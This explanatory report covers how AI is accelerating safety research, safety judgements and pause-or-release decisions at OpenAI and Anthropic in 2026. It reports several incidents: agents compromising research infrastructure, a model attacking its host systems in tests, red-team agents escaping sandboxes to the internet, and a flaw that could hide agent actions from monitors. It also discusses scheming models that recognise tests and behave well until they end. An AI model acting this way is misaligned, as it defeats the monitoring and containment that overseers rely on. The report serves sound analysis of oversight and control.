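Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, and found nearly all the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

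The experiment by Chen and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which Claude chose its own starting point, and the human ideas did not improve the results. But people had chosen the problem in both sets, and Claude began both by reading human research, which it tended to follow closely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of its methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published idea. Claude could choose a method without help when a test measured its progress. The NeurIPS questions had no such test, so the model had to decide for itself when an approach had failed.

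OpenAI's own figures show a similar division of work. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

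Only a tiny share of the text those agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people did nearly all the planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. The agents could therefore have a large influence on what researchers decide to do, even if little of their text is planning.

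Anthropic tries to measure that influence more directly. It said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase depends on what the models count as leading.

According to gentic.news, Anthropic also measured smaller choices by comparing what its researchers chose to do next in a research session with what its best model would have chosen. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic still thought people were better at judging which problems matter and recognising dead ends, which fits what happened in the two NeurIPS projects.

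As work has sped up, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

### Judging whether a system is safe

Proof-checking software lets people conclusively check some of AI's most impressive work, but no equivalent software can verify that an AI system is safe. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from a research version of Claude. Groups that maintain proof-checking software said they had verified it.

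Developers cannot safely try out a powerful AI system's most dangerous actions, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, searches for signs of deception inside the model, and experiments on weaker systems. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research are honest.

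Evidence from several tests is hard to combine when the tests share a weakness. Suppose each of three tests would wrongly clear a scheming model 10 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, only one scheming model in 1,000 will pass all three. But if 5 per cent of scheming models can recognise any test and behave well until it is over, about 5 per cent will pass all three, even if each test still misses only 10 per cent overall. That is 50 times as many as if the tests failed independently. A developer that assumes independence could therefore greatly underestimate the danger, even if it reports each test's results correctly.

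Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such errors harder to find. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might put its test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. If AI produces far more experiments, reviewers will also have more trouble working out which experiments depend on the same assumption.

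Scientists have often made bad judgements too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. An AI developer, however, may discover a mistake about alignment only after releasing a dangerous system. This argument is strongest for systems powerful enough to take control. Developers get some feedback from the failures of weaker systems, but it helps only if more powerful systems fail in similar ways.

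People already struggle to judge this kind of evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, before it could fully automate that research. METR finished its review in May, about three months after the date of Anthropic's report. If developers start releasing models more often than every three months, outside reviews that take this long will arrive too late to affect the decisions they concern.

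### Five limits on human supervision

Human judgement also shapes a model before anyone assesses it. People select training data, rate a model's answers, audit its behaviour and oversee its work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in this supervision. The group, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks psychology and the social sciences can help with all five.

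The simplest bottleneck is human attention, since one person can read only so many records of what AI agents have done. AI can help by reading all of them and picking out the suspicious ones. OpenAI does this with monitors that examine its models' reasoning and actions.

Another bottleneck is expertise. A reviewer who isn't a security specialist may be unable to tell whether a model's software fix removes a vulnerability or introduces a new one. AI can explain or criticise the fix, but the reviewer then has to judge what it says. People also find it hard to reason about what would have happened under different conditions. If a model does nothing harmful in a test, a supervisor may not know whether it would have behaved the same way with more access or less monitoring. AI can rerun the test under hundreds of conditions, but someone still has to think of the one that would change the model's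 behaviour.

The remaining two bottlenecks have less to do with time. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, so the same grader may rate an answer differently after seeing a worse one. AI could show the answers in different orders and average the ratings, which would reduce that bias but not one that every grader shares. People also hold conflicting values, and a system that collects their ratings faster can still leave open which values should take priority.

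Voudouris and colleagues want to amplify human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI produces more work. Human judgement would remain central, but each judgement, and each mistake, would affect more work.

### Releasing and pausing

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly delayed or paused work after their models exceeded their instructions or got out of the environments meant to contain them. OpenAI acted first, on 20 July, when it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For the next two weeks it did no reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release.

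OpenAI's next decision concerned Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Astra having reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

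The company could act within a day partly because it had already decided what to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level, even during development. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development. Writing the rule in advance left less to decide in August, as Hill's account of authority would suggest. A group of company leaders advises on safeguards under the framework, but OpenAI has not said who made the August decision.

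Restarting took longer. OpenAI resumed smaller training runs after two weeks but held back its largest until 28 August, 39 days after the July shutdown. In the meantime, it strengthened its security and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), began rewriting its safety framework.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from tests of whether models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a difficult task. Astra never tried this, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off.

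A model that behaves well in all of 100 tests could still plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and 1,000 clean tests would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent. Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much people would gain from the model. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so somebody still had to decide what was sufficient. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

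Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. On 28 September it also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company also thought the model should be better at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after holding back GPT-6.1.

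AI contributed most clearly to the decision to resume training on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its restrictions. It also concluded that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

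This work was useful, and people might have taken much longer to do it. But an agent that wanted to escape later would have a reason not to report the best escape route. Nothing suggests that these agents withheld one, but the possibility is a good reason for outsiders to check as well. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

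OpenAI's accounts of these decisions describe AI systems that took tests, monitored agents and looked for flaws. The accounts do not mention an AI system advising the company to pause or release a model. OpenAI's leaders may have asked for such advice in private, but the company says people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Anthropic's main decision was to pause the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, this gave Anthropic an extra six weeks to improve its security and move technical staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it. That makes it a clearer case of strategic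 judgement than OpenAI's August pause, because no test result required it. The delay was also an early test of Anthropic's stated priorities, since the company had begun selling shares to the public 11 days earlier.

More restrictions may follow. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 22 November he argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them. Exame describes a debate among staff at both companies about keeping future models inside the laboratory or ending the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping a model in the laboratory would leave some of the danger in place, since several of the year's incidents involved unreleased models.

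A pause on one model can also leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. But the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction and implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. This did no harm if the aim was to keep Astra secure, but a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would have achieved much less than the fall in work on Astra suggests.

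### Choosing a system's values

AI already makes many of the small value judgements that go into training. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model criticises and revises its own answers, then chooses between pairs of answers to produce training data, so people have fewer answers to rate. The model has a lot to interpret when it applies a principle such as avoiding harm.

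Tests of a model's behaviour also depend on value judgements. One of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied was violating privacy, which they defined as revealing or acting on personal information "where it should not", so someone had to decide where that was. Suppose a beekeeper asks an AI system at the pesticide regulator whether a neighbouring grower has ever broken the spraying rules. One test might count answering as a violation of the grower's privacy, while another might count refusing to answer as a failure to inform the public. An automated researcher could train the model to pass either test in a couple of days, but someone would need to choose the test.

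Mistakes in these choices may be hard to see. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists moral blind spots among the human errors that can enter a model's training. If every grader ignores the welfare of insects, for example, their ratings will agree with one another and won't show that anything is missing.

Release decisions also involve values. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to block some legitimate work at first, including work to defend computer systems. It limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders later. AI could help estimate how many attacks these restrictions would prevent and how many repairs they would delay, but OpenAI still had to decide how many delayed repairs to accept for each attack prevented.

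### Which decisions have sped up

Of these tasks, only fixing a known fault has good measurements of speed. Once a developer has a reliable test, AI can find a promising fix within a day or two. That speed may not last as researchers move on to harder faults. Five copies of Claude could try 150 methods in 48 hours because each method took only half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, five copies would need 90 days to try the same 150 methods.

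OpenAI also stopped work quickly when it found a problem, though mostly because it treated the situation as an emergency and had written some of the rules beforehand. Restarting took 11 to 39 days, and the most visible reason was that the company had to strengthen its defences. AI agents may have shortened the September pause by finding flaws quickly, but OpenAI has not estimated by how much.

No comparable figures exist for how long developers take to choose a research direction, judge whether a system is safe or agree on its values. AI gives them more results to consider. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that developers can reach a conclusion before they have good enough evidence for it.

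Anthropic has now deliberately slowed one of these stages. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Suppose AI takes 60 hours to fix the faults it finds in a new model, as Sonnet 5 did, and the wait begins afterwards. The two stages would then take 16.5 days. If AI found fixes ten times faster, the two stages would still take 14.25 days, and people would have the same two weeks to decide whether to trust the model.
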